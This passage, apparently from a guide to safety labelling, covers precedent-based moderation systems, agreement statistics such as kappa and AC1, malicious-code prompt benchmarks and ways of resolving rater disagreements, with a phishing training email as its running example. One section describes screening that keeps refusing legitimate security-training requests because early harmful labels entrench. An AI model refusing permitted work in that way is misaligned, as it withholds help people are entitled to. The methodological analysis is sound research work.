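These F1 scores are for the random posts, where Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Fewer than 30 of those 1,000 posts were harmful, so a gap of 0.01 isn't meaningful. Gemma 4's results changed more than its F1 scores show. With examples, it caught 92% of the harmful posts instead of 67%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. Most of the other open models did worse with examples than with rules.

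Models agreed with each other about equally well under both methods. With prototypical examples, Gemma 4 and Gemini scored 0.82 for agreement beyond chance on the moderated posts. With full rules, Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.78. The pairs differ, so the higher score doesn't show that examples produce more agreement. Gemma 4 gave the same label under both methods to 82% of the moderated posts. It called 27 posts, including "You're going to hell", safe with rules and harmful with examples. The human reviewers agreed with the rules-based label on 22 of them.

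The examples probably helped less than they could have, for two reasons. First, they carried the platform's own labels, and human reviewers judged about one in six of the moderated posts to be safe. If the examples had a similar error rate, many of the labels the models learned from were wrong. Second, violating examples outnumbered safe ones by ninety to ten. Open models received them in three batches, but each batch still had two to four times as many violating posts as safe ones, and one harmful verdict from any batch was enough to flag the post. The safe examples came from news media, universities, governments and similar organisations, so a joke between friends would usually resemble a rude post more than any of them.

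A follow-up on the same benchmark suggests that similar examples can help. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Each model received the five posts most similar to the one under review, whether safe or harmful, with the benchmark's labels. With these examples, Jev's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79 when it had to choose a label. Laya's accuracy rose from 47% to 66% when it chose a label, but fell from 62% to 51% when it gave a probability. The benchmark may overstate the method's benefit, because a quarter of its posts were included for their resemblance to other posts in it.

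Mazzoni and Failla also tested rules and precedents together. On comments from six Reddit communities, Jev identified the broken rule, or correctly found none, 53% of the time with the rules alone and 65% of the time when it also had five past decisions. Laya did slightly worse with the past decisions added. A team can therefore use both rules and examples, but it should check that its own model benefits from the combination.

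All these results concern social media posts. A moderator can judge a post by what it contains, whereas the label of a request may depend on why the user is asking. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies requests to an assistant and describes an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the instructor hosts for the purpose. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would block this request, but a case showing that a controlled teaching exercise is acceptable might allow it.

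One study tested three open models with either a long list of safety rules or a short rule with illustrative cases. With the cases, all three gave fewer harmful answers than with the long list, including when attackers disguised their requests. The long list also made every model less helpful with safe requests. For example, a model might react to the word "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. But adding cases was not always better than adding nothing. One model resisted both kinds of disguised request best with no added instructions, and another resisted one kind best that way. Because the version with cases also had shorter rules, it is hard to credit the cases alone for the improvement over the long list.

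### Letting precedents decide: Case Law Grounding

In these experiments, a model could read the examples and then ignore them. Caputo notes that legal precedents, by contrast, have the special role of binding later judges, including those who disagree with them. Researchers began adapting the idea of precedent to AI around 2023. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed that experts, the public and language models build a shared library of cases to complement written principles.

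Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, which they first posted in 2023, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Software finds the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable, depending on whether its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision.
3. The most common decision among the chosen precedents becomes the new decision. If there is a tie, the most similar case decides.

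Suppose a user asks for a fake invoice to test a company's accounts department. The search finds three past decisions: the phishing email for staff training (acceptable), a fake invoice to send to a stranger (harmful), and a simulated phone scam for a bank's employees (acceptable). A rater marks the two employee exercises as precedents and sets the stranger's invoice aside, so the request is labelled acceptable. The rater doesn't have to answer the broader question "Is this harmful?", and a reviewer can see which cases led to the label.

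Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of online workers rated posts for toxicity from 1 to 5. Other participants did the same tasks with written guidelines. In four of the five groups, decisions made with precedents were significantly more accurate than those made with guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for a language model.

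After reviewing the past cases, the participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow those cases. In the four groups where the procedure had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with guidelines. People apparently could recognise relevant precedents but didn't reliably follow them. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, binding precedents made no significant difference, but people who read the precedents and then decided freely did 20 points better. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators tolerate more ambiguity than those elsewhere.

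The study is small. Its human results for the three Reddit communities cover 60 comments, and those for one community cover only 10. The written guidelines were ordinary community rules without detailed rulings on borderline cases. The study counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the moderators had done or the group's average toxicity rating, which favours a method that copies past decisions. The study therefore shows that binding precedents can reproduce a group's existing judgements, which is useful for consistency, but not that those judgements were good.

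### A library of cases: Case as Judge

Chen and Zhang's procedure still needs someone to judge whether each old case applies. In *Case as Judge* (November 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social platform RedNote, replace that judgement with a similarity score. Their library can hold tens of thousands of cases. Each case includes the original post, a structured summary, an embedding, a label, the reason for the label and a *similarity threshold*, which is how closely a new post must match before the case can influence that post's label.

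When a new post arrives, a model first rewrites it as a structured summary with its topic, its main claim and the exact phrases that might be harmful. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases. Each case that meets its own threshold counts as one vote for its label, and the system chooses the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it chooses the one whose cases are more similar on average. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a person.

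For example, a request for a training email might retrieve 16 cases, of which only seven are similar enough to count. If five are acceptable and two are harmful, the system labels the request acceptable. The researchers set the thresholds by testing how many violations each case helped catch and how many safe posts it wrongly flagged. Cases whose harm is only implied get higher thresholds, because a loose match to them is more likely to be a false alarm.

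Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 RedNote posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk. They drew the library's cases from 40,000 of these posts and tested the system on another 5,000. They also simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, such as one for factual statements about a single person, which changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts.

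| Method | Average precision / recall before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Case as Judge | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also consults examples | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |

Precision is the share of posts given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that get it. The system adapted well without retraining, but it needed new labels for the affected cases. A fifth of all posts changed label. At that rate, about 8,000 cases in the 40,000-case library would need relabelling. Whether relabelling takes less work than retraining depends on how quickly moderators can find and check those cases.

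The library's size and balance of labels also affect performance. Average F1 was 0.64 with 1,000 cases and 0.84 with 40,000. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the least common, F1 fell to 0.69, because common labels get more votes just by being common. This supports the suspicion that the shortage of safe examples hurt the models on Bluesky.

To control quality, Lu and colleagues keep new cases in a separate log until moderators have audited a sample. A batch can enter the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels match the moderators' judgement under the current policy. Otherwise, it goes back for correction.

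A 95% rule is strict for clear cases but can be loose for borderline ones. If 10% of a batch is borderline, half of those labels could be wrong and the batch would still pass, as long as all the clear cases were right. A team that cares about borderline requests could audit them separately and require 95% agreement on them.

Most of this evidence again comes from posts. The researchers also tested the system on CoPro, a public set of harmful prompts and their safe rewrites. The system's average precision and recall were about 90%, compared with about 85% for Class-RAG. This test is closer to screening requests, but a harmful prompt and its safe rewrite may be easier to tell apart than two versions of the training email.

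### When an early decision was wrong

The main objection to precedents is that they entrench early mistakes. If a hurried rater labels the first request for a security training email harmful, the system will use that case to label the next similar request harmful too. Both cases are then in the library, and after a few months there may be a dozen. A careful rater who then labels one such request acceptable adds only one precedent against twelve, so security trainers still can't get these emails, even though the labels are very consistent.

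Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency and bias. Lu and colleagues point out that the risk grows when many cases are nearly identical, because one mistake can then count many times. In their tests, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.70 when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. Making precedents binding was what helped most of Chen and Zhang's participants, but it also stops raters from correcting a bad precedent.

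A team can revise its library of past decisions. When a policy changes, Lu and colleagues' moderators search for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a few example posts. They check what they find, update the labels and reasons, and keep a versioned record of the changes. A mistake in a trained classifier is much harder to locate, because nobody can point to the part of the model that contains it. Courts can overturn precedents, and a team can likewise require raters to follow past decisions until it revises them.

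But versioning helps only after someone has noticed the mistake. Lu and colleagues' search starts from a policy change, and in the phishing example the policy never changed. An audit might also miss the error if the moderators who check new cases learned the boundary from the old ones. A safer check is to have raters label a sample of old cases without seeing the stored labels, and to include subject experts, such as a security trainer, among the raters.

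Recorded reasons make these errors easier to find. If the reason recorded for the first case is "harmful, because nobody would need a realistic phishing email", anyone who has run a phishing training exercise can see that it is false. The team can then correct the case, list the later decisions that relied on it, and reconsider each one. The team shouldn't reverse them all automatically, because some of the requests may still be harmful for another reason, such as the email being addressed to the user's landlord.

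## Measuring agreement between raters

To check whether its guideline and past decisions produce consistent labels, a team can give the same requests to several raters and compare their labels. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of requests that two raters label the same way.

Percentage agreement is hard to interpret because raters also agree by chance. Suppose two raters each flag 4% of requests at random. They will still agree on about 92% of requests, because both pass nearly everything. *Chance-corrected* coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

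### The formulas

Many of these coefficients share one form, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative number means agreement worse than chance.

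*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters. If one flags a share *a* of the requests and the other a share *b*, then

Pₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The first term is the chance that both flag a request, and the second is the chance that both pass it. For the lottery raters, Pₑ is 0.92, the same as their observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

*Fleiss' kappa* is for three or more raters, provided that every request gets the same number of labels. Agreement on one request is the share of pairs of raters who match. If Ana labels the training email acceptable while Ben and Carla label it harmful, one pair out of three matches. In general, if *h* of *n* raters label a request harmful, agreement on it is

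[*h*(*h* − 1) + (*n* − *h*)(*n* − *h* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Pₒ is the average of this over all requests. To calculate Pₑ, Fleiss pooled the labels from all raters. If *f* is the share of all labels that are "harmful", then Pₑ = *f*² + (1 − *f*)².

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same request, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. Each request contributes whatever pairs of labels it has, so alpha still works when raters skip some requests. It also works for ordered scales, because the team chooses how much each disagreement counts. With squared distances on a four-point scale, a one-step disagreement counts as 1 and a three-step disagreement counts as 9. With only two possible labels and none missing, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss'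 kappa.

*AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet devised, rests on a different idea of luck. The data-labelling company Scale explains the reasoning in a guide to these measures: some items have a textbook answer, others are hard, and chance matters mainly on the hard ones. Gwet estimated the share of hard items from how evenly the labels divide. With two labels the estimate is 4*f*(1 − *f*), which is 1 when half the labels are "harmful" and close to 0 when hardly any are. Two people guessing between two labels match half the time, so

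Pₑ = 2*f*(1 − *f*)

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (*PABAK*) fixes chance agreement (Pₑ) at 0.5, the value expected if raters labelled every request by tossing a coin. The kappa formula then reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, so PABAK is percentage agreement (Pₒ) on a different scale.

| Measure | Number of raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two, or the average over pairs | Yes, using the pairs available | Treats every mismatch alike |
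| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Yes, in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, same number per request | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Yes | Yes |
| AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Yes, in a version called AC2 |
| PABAK | Two | No | No |

Weighted Cohen's kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. For continuous scores, such as harm from 0 to 100, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends intraclass correlations instead. These estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters.

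### Two worked cases

Suppose that raters A and B label 1,000 ordinary requests, taken as they arrive from users:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 20 | 20 |
| **A passes** | 20 | 940 |

They then label 100 borderline requests, such as the training email and its variants:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 36 | 14 |
| **A passes** | 14 | 36 |

On the ordinary requests, each rater flags 40 out of 1,000. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 0.96. On the borderline requests, each rater flags exactly half, so chance agreement is 0.5 under all three formulas and each coefficient is (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.44.

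| | Ordinary requests | Borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 96% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| When A flags a request, how often B does too | 50% | 72% |

The two kappas are nearly the same although the raters disagree on 4% of requests in one set and 28% in the other. The last row of the table explains why. When two raters flag equally often, kappa can also be written as

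(share of A's flags that B repeats − B's flag rate) / (1 − B's flag rate)

On ordinary requests, B flags half of the requests that A flags, compared with 4% expected by chance. On borderline requests, B flags 72% of those A flags, compared with 50% expected by chance. In both sets, the raters' agreement above chance is a little under half of the maximum possible.

The same thing happens in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters choosing between two answers agreed 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. On a yes-or-no question that raters answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.41, but AC1 was 0.85. These kappa and AC1 values imply that raters agreed on the yes-or-no question about 88% of the time.

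### Low kappa when harm is rare

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox* or *prevalence paradox*. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* modelled pairs of raters with equal accuracy and found that the effect becomes noticeable once more than about 60% of items belong to one class. User requests are far more imbalanced than that, since the great majority are acceptable.

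Kappa can be 0 even when raters agree on almost every item. If A passes every request and B flags 3%, they agree on 97%, but the formula also puts chance agreement at 97%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used language models to find reports of AI harms in social media comments, and two people checked the models' output. Nearly all of it was correct, and one person marked every item in some subsets correct, so kappa for those subsets was 0.000.

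Researchers often respond by reporting AC1 and describing kappa as artificially low. That can be fair, but AC1 can be artificially high. The two lottery raters, who never read a request, would score 0.92 on AC1 and 0.85 on PABAK. Gwet's estimate of how many items are hard is low whenever one label dominates, so it would be low here even though these raters are guessing on every request. This matters because harmful requests can be both rare and hard to recognise. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the same measurement.

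*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, shows why a skewed set of labels shouldn't excuse every low kappa. Three researchers who had no part in building it checked 110 items, ten from each category of risk:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the category right? | 92.7% | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Is the item harmful? | 73.9% | 0.26 | 0.60 |

*KSAFE-MM* attributes the low kappas to skew, since nearly all the items were valid. That explanation is reasonable for the category question. But on harmfulness, a pair of raters disagreed about one item in four, which is a lot for a benchmark of harmful items, and AC1 fell too. Judged by kappa alone, the harm labels would have looked better than the category labels.

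A team that screens requests needs to know how often a second rater would have given a user's request the same label, which percentage agreement measures directly. It also needs to know whether raters can pick out the same harmful requests. The simplest measure of this, which needs no correction, is how many of the requests flagged by at least one rater were flagged by both. In the ordinary set, both raters flagged only 20 of 60.

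### High scores that come from easy cases

Kappa and AC1 can both hide disagreement on borderline requests when clear cases heavily outnumber them. Suppose 60 of 1,000 requests are borderline, and two raters label every clear case correctly but each toss a coin for every borderline one. On average, they both flag 15 of the 60, both pass 15 and split on 30.

| What the raters labelled | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
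|---|---|---|---|
| 920 clearly acceptable, 20 clearly harmful, 60 borderline | 97% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 740 clearly acceptable, 200 clearly harmful, 60 borderline | 97% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| The 60 borderline requests alone | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row's kappa of 0.92 would pass any published standard, even though whether a security trainer gets the phishing email depends on a coin flip. The first two rows differ only in how the 940 clear requests divide between acceptable and harmful. A team could therefore raise its kappa from 0.68 to 0.92, without improving anyone's judgement, by replacing 180 clearly acceptable requests with clearly harmful ones, such as the request for a neighbour's bank password.

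### Running an agreement study

The remedy is to sample clear and borderline requests separately and report a result for each. Good sources of borderline requests include past disputes and requests close to the guideline's boundary rulings. Classifier scores can suggest candidates, but people have to confirm them. The people who select the requests shouldn't be the raters under study. If a team picks requests *because* A and B disagreed about them, A and B will show low agreement on them. Röttger and colleagues avoided this by giving their disputed posts to new raters.

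Raters should then label the requests without discussing them or seeing each other's answers. They also shouldn't see labels suggested by a model, because two raters who accept the same suggestion will agree even if neither would have chosen it. The team should calculate agreement before anyone settles the disputes, because settling them removes the disagreement the team is trying to measure.

The report needs percentage agreement, a coefficient, and the *prevalence*, which is the share of harmful requests in the set. Printing all four counts, as in the tables for A and B, is even better because readers can then work out any coefficient. A team that also wants one figure for all its traffic can weight the percentage agreement on clear and borderline requests by each group's share of traffic. If agreement is 99% on clear requests and 72% on borderline ones, and borderline requests make up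 5% of traffic, overall agreement is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 72%, or about 98%. Kappas can't be averaged this way, because chance agreement has to be calculated from the combined set.

The report also needs a margin of error for kappa, usually calculated with a *bootstrap*. A program draws 100 requests at random from the 100 that the raters labelled, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for that sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the set includes many near-copies of one request, the program should draw them as a group, because they don't provide independent evidence.

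The interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.62 for the 100 borderline requests and from roughly 0.34 to 0.62 for the 1,000 ordinary ones. The second interval is only slightly narrower, despite ten times the labelling, because almost all the information about harmful requests comes from the 60 that at least one rater flagged. Estimating the borderline figure to within ±0.1 would take about 310 borderline requests.

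Finally, the team should compare how often each rater flags. In the worked case the 28 disagreements split evenly, with each rater flagging 14 requests that the other passed. If A had instead flagged all 28 and B had passed them all, agreement would still be 72%, and Fleiss' kappa, AC1 and PABAK would all stay at 0.44. Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.48, because two raters with such different flagging rates would agree less often by chance. A would now flag 64 requests and B only 36, and the odds of all 28 disagreements falling the same way by chance are less than one in a hundred million. A team would handle this case, where A is stricter than B, differently from an even split, which would have suggested that both raters were unsure.

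### The malicious-code studies

Two studies from 2026 show most of these effects. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody had five language models label 3,133 prompts from four public collections. The models labelled whether each prompt asked for runnable code, such as a program that records keystrokes, or for knowledge, such as how these programs work. They did not label prompts as harmful or acceptable, and nearly all the prompts were meant to be harmful. Fleiss' kappa was 0.876.

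For the follow-up, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), they switched to five cheaper models and enlarged the set to 6,675 prompts from eight collections. Kappa fell to 0.767, with a bootstrap interval of 0.755 to 0.777. The results for single collections vary far more than that interval suggests:

| Collection | Prompts | Share the panel labelled "code" | Average agreement between two judges | Fleiss' kappa |
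|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 100% | 98.9% | −0.01 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 100% | 97.5% | −0.01 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 99.9% | 92.5% | −0.02 |
| RedCode | 160 | 100% | 85.0% | −0.08 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 24% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 71% | 90.1% | 0.77 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 39% | 83.9% | 0.66 |

The eighth collection contributed only ten prompts, too few for a useful kappa. Four of the eight collections show the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one label dominates. RedCode and CySecBench have almost the same percentage agreement, but kappa is slightly below zero for RedCode and 0.66 for CySecBench, because the judges labelled nearly everything in RedCode as code. When one label covers more than 95% of a collection, Young and Moody propose reporting percentage agreement alongside or instead of kappa and marking the collection as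 skewed.

They also call kappa uninformative for these four collections, which seems slightly too strong for RedCode. On 60 of its 160 prompts, exactly one judge dissented by choosing the label "knowledge", and the judges were unanimous on the rest. So no two judges ever gave that label to the same prompt. The 85% agreement doesn't show this, but a kappa below zero does hint at it.

The dissent may have come largely from one judge. Nemotron labelled 60.6% of the prompts as code, while the other four judges labelled between 68.7% and 73.7% as code. Each pair of those four had a kappa of 0.80 to 0.87, but Nemotron's kappas with them were only 0.63 to 0.73. Removing Nemotron would have raised the panel's kappa to 0.832, but it would also have changed the outcome on 183 prompts, 179 of which would have lost their majority label. A team that drops the rater who disagrees most to improve its agreement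 score may be hiding borderline cases.

The service that ran one of the judge models blocked 123 prompts before the model could label them, and 115 of these came from AdvBench, a collection of bluntly harmful instructions. Fleiss' kappa needs a label from every judge, so the kappa of 0.91 for AdvBench covers only 405 of its 520 prompts. Krippendorff's alpha could have used the other four judges' labels for the blocked prompts.

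Young and Moody attribute the fall in kappa from the first study to the second to harder prompts. The change of judges probably mattered too, because kappa also fell on collections used in both studies, from 0.775 to 0.664 on CySecBench and from 0.942 to 0.910 on AdvBench. Neither study compared its labels with those of human raters, so the kappa values measure agreement among models and don't show whether people would label the prompts the same way.

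### SalamahBench

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between human raters in two studies with different sampling for *SalamahBench*, a set of harmful prompts in Arabic. In the first, two experts independently labelled 500 prompts as harmful or not. The prompts were a random sample of 10,754 candidates, most of them from public collections of harmful prompts. The experts agreed on 94.4% of the prompts, with a kappa of 0.82 (interval 0.75 to 0.88).

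Because of this result, only one person labelled each of the other 10,254 prompts, which saved nearly half of the work. But at the same rate of disagreement, a second expert would have given a different harm label to about 570 of those prompts, and borderline prompts are probably overrepresented among these disagreements. Having a second expert label only the doubtful prompts would still have saved most of that work.

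The experts also checked each prompt's category, such as privacy or hate, and agreed on 94.2% of the 291 prompts where this applied. Both saw the same proposed category and only had to accept or reject it, so they would probably have agreed less if each had chosen from the full list.

The second study covered 1,440 responses from three Arabic language models. Abdelnasser and colleagues took equal numbers from 12 categories of harm and six varieties of Arabic, and aimed for half the responses in each group to be ones that at least one guard model had flagged. Two experts labelled each response in several ways:

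| Question | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 85.8% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Did the model refuse? | 90.8% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Which variety of Arabic is it in? | 98.1% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Kappa ranks the three questions in the opposite order from the other measures. The experts disagreed least about the variety of Arabic, but 1,418 of the responses were in the standard written form, so the estimated chance agreement was very high, which lowered kappa. On safety, where the sampling had made the two labels closer to equally common, the coefficients are nearly equal. When the researchers counted three safety labels instead of two, agreement fell to 78.1% and kappa to 0.60, as expected with a second boundary.

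### Why figures from different datasets can't be ranked

SalamahBench reported a kappa of 0.82 for prompts, and Ferrao and colleagues reported 0.55. The difference doesn't show that SalamahBench had better raters or a better guideline, because the two studies labelled different kinds of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that classifiers scored as uncertain, while SalamahBench drew its Arabic sample at random from collections of mostly harmful prompts. SalamahBench's own two studies also don't show that prompts are easier to label than responses, because the researchers deliberately included extra responses that a guard model had flagged.

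Prevalence alone can produce gaps of this size. Suppose two raters each label 95% of harmful requests and 95% of acceptable ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of requests in any set, but kappa will be 0.81 if half the requests are harmful, 0.73 if a fifth are, and 0.40 if 4% are. AC1 rises over the same range, but by less, from 0.81 to 0.85 to 0.89. A team that tested these raters on a balanced set in spring and on ordinary traffic in autumn might wrongly conclude from kappa that they had become much less accurate.

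Values of different agreement coefficients can't be compared with each other. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports both coefficients for clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. For one pair of clinicians and one disorder, the same diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. If one paper reports kappa and another reports AC1, the second paper's labels may look more reliable only because it used a different coefficient.

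Agreement scores can be meaningfully compared when most things stay fixed. If a team gives the same requests to the same kind of raters under two versions of a guideline and uses the same coefficient, it can attribute the difference in agreement to the wording. Röttger and colleagues compared three sets of instructions this way, with all three groups labelling the same 200 posts.

### Conventional cut-offs

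Researchers often want a score above which labels count as good enough. The most widely used scale comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but they thought the scale would be a useful guide. People have since come to treat the labels as verdicts. Both worked cases are "moderate" on this scale, which makes it look as if the raters did about equally well in each.

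Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, is stricter. He advises relying on labels only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more lenient, describing kappas above 0.6 as generally acceptable. A dataset with a score of 0.63 therefore has "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but is acceptable by the *Guide*'s standard and unreliable by Krippendorff's. James points out that none of these thresholds is universally accepted, and cites researchers who prefer to compare a score with the one obtained by repeating the same study.

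Some papers also apply the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, which makes results look better. In the personality disorder study, the kappa of 0.565 was "moderate" and the AC1 of 0.757 was "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1.

A cut-off also has to apply to the label that a team will use. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reported an alpha of 0.57 for one person's grade on a five-point scale, well below Krippendorff's minimum, but a reliability of 0.80 for the panel average. The researchers based their analysis on panel averages and majority verdicts. A team that takes the majority of several raters can likewise accept lower agreement between individuals on most requests. A majority won't help when a request divides raters evenly, because a second panel would have an even chance of reaching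 the opposite verdict.

For screening requests, a limit on the disagreement rate is easier to justify than a kappa threshold of 0.67 or 0.8. A disagreement rate of 28% on borderline requests means that the label for more than one in four of them depends on who was working. A team can decide whether that is tolerable by considering the consequences of a wrong label. It might accept 28% for requests like the training email, where a wrong label annoys a trainer or puts one more scam email into circulation, but allow at most 5% for requests about weapons.

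## What to do when raters disagree

After measuring agreement, a team has a list of requests that its raters labelled differently, and it needs one label for each. It can correct a mistake, amend the guideline, ask another person to decide, take a majority vote, give reliable raters more weight, or keep the full spread of labels. The right choice depends on why the raters disagreed. For the training email, the reasons might be:

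| Why the raters disagree | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| Ben overlooked the words "for staff training" | Correct his label |
| The guideline doesn't mention training material | Add a boundary ruling and relabel similar requests |
| Carla has never heard of simulated phishing | Give her a background note, or ask someone who knows the field |
| The rule is clear, but raters sometimes slip | Take a majority vote, or weight the raters |
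| The rule calls for judgement and the team needs a label now | Ask one person to decide and record the reason |
| The raters hold different values about deception | Keep the spread of labels and let whoever owns the policy choose |

Asking raters to justify their labels helps to tell these apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts that some raters called hateful and others merely offensive, along with the words each rater highlighted as the basis for their decision. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Most of these raters had noticed much the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful, so telling them to read more carefully would have achieved little.

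Other disputes are plain mistakes. Alipour and colleagues found that in 93% of disputed Reddit cases that a bot opened and a person closed, the person had approved a comment the bot had just removed. One filter for transgender topics removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren". Raters don't need to vote on a case like that, but the filter should be fixed.

### What a majority vote can and can't do

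Suppose that 60% of all qualified raters would flag the training email, and that a team picks three of them at random. The panel flags the email if all three do, or if exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A second panel, picked the same way, also has a 0.648 chance of flagging the email. Both panels flag it with probability 0.648², or about 0.42, and both pass it with probability 0.352², or about 0.12. They agree about 54% of the time. Two single raters would agree 52% of the time, so tripling the number of raters raises agreement by only about two percentage points.

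| Share of raters who would flag the request | Two single raters agree | Two panels of three agree | Two panels of nine agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 95% | More than 99% |
| 75% | 63% | 74% | 91% |
| 60% | 52% | 54% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well in the top row, where one rater in ten makes a mistake and the other two outvote them. It helps little when a request divides raters. If 60% of raters favour one label, each panel would need about 90 raters before two panels agreed 95% of the time, and at an even split no number of raters would be enough. A security trainer whose request falls in the bottom row gets the email or a refusal depending on which panel labelled it.

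### Weighting raters by reliability

A vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. A team could give the careful one more weight, but it usually has no answer key with which to find out who is careful. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where nobody knew the patient's true answer. For harm labels, their method works like this:

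1. Take the majority label for each request as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater flags harmful requests and how often they flag acceptable ones. Estimate the prevalence of harmful requests too.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each request is harmful.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting a request with a probability of 0.8 as eight-tenths of a harmful request and two-tenths of an acceptable one. Stop when the numbers settle.

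Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through the third step with invented numbers, which fit the training email well. Suppose that 20% of requests are harmful, so the odds of harm start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each label then multiplies the odds:

| Rater | Flags harmful requests | Flags acceptable requests | Label for the email | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
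| Ben | 75% | 40% | Harmful | 0.75 / 0.40 = 1.88 |
| Carla | 65% | 30% | Harmful | 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17 |
| Ana | 90% | 20% | Acceptable | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 |

The final odds that the email is harmful are 0.25 × 1.88 × 2.17 × 0.125, or about 0.127, which is a probability of 0.11. The majority labelled it harmful, but the method gives an 89% chance that it is acceptable. Ben and Carla flag so many acceptable requests that their flags are only weak evidence of harm, while Ana rarely passes a harmful request.

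The method also works for raters who are biased but attentive. If a rater flags 99% of harmful requests and 60% of acceptable ones, their flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by only 1.65, but their pass divides those odds by 40. A rater who flags 90% of requests without reading them doesn't change the odds, because they flag harmful and acceptable requests at the same rate.

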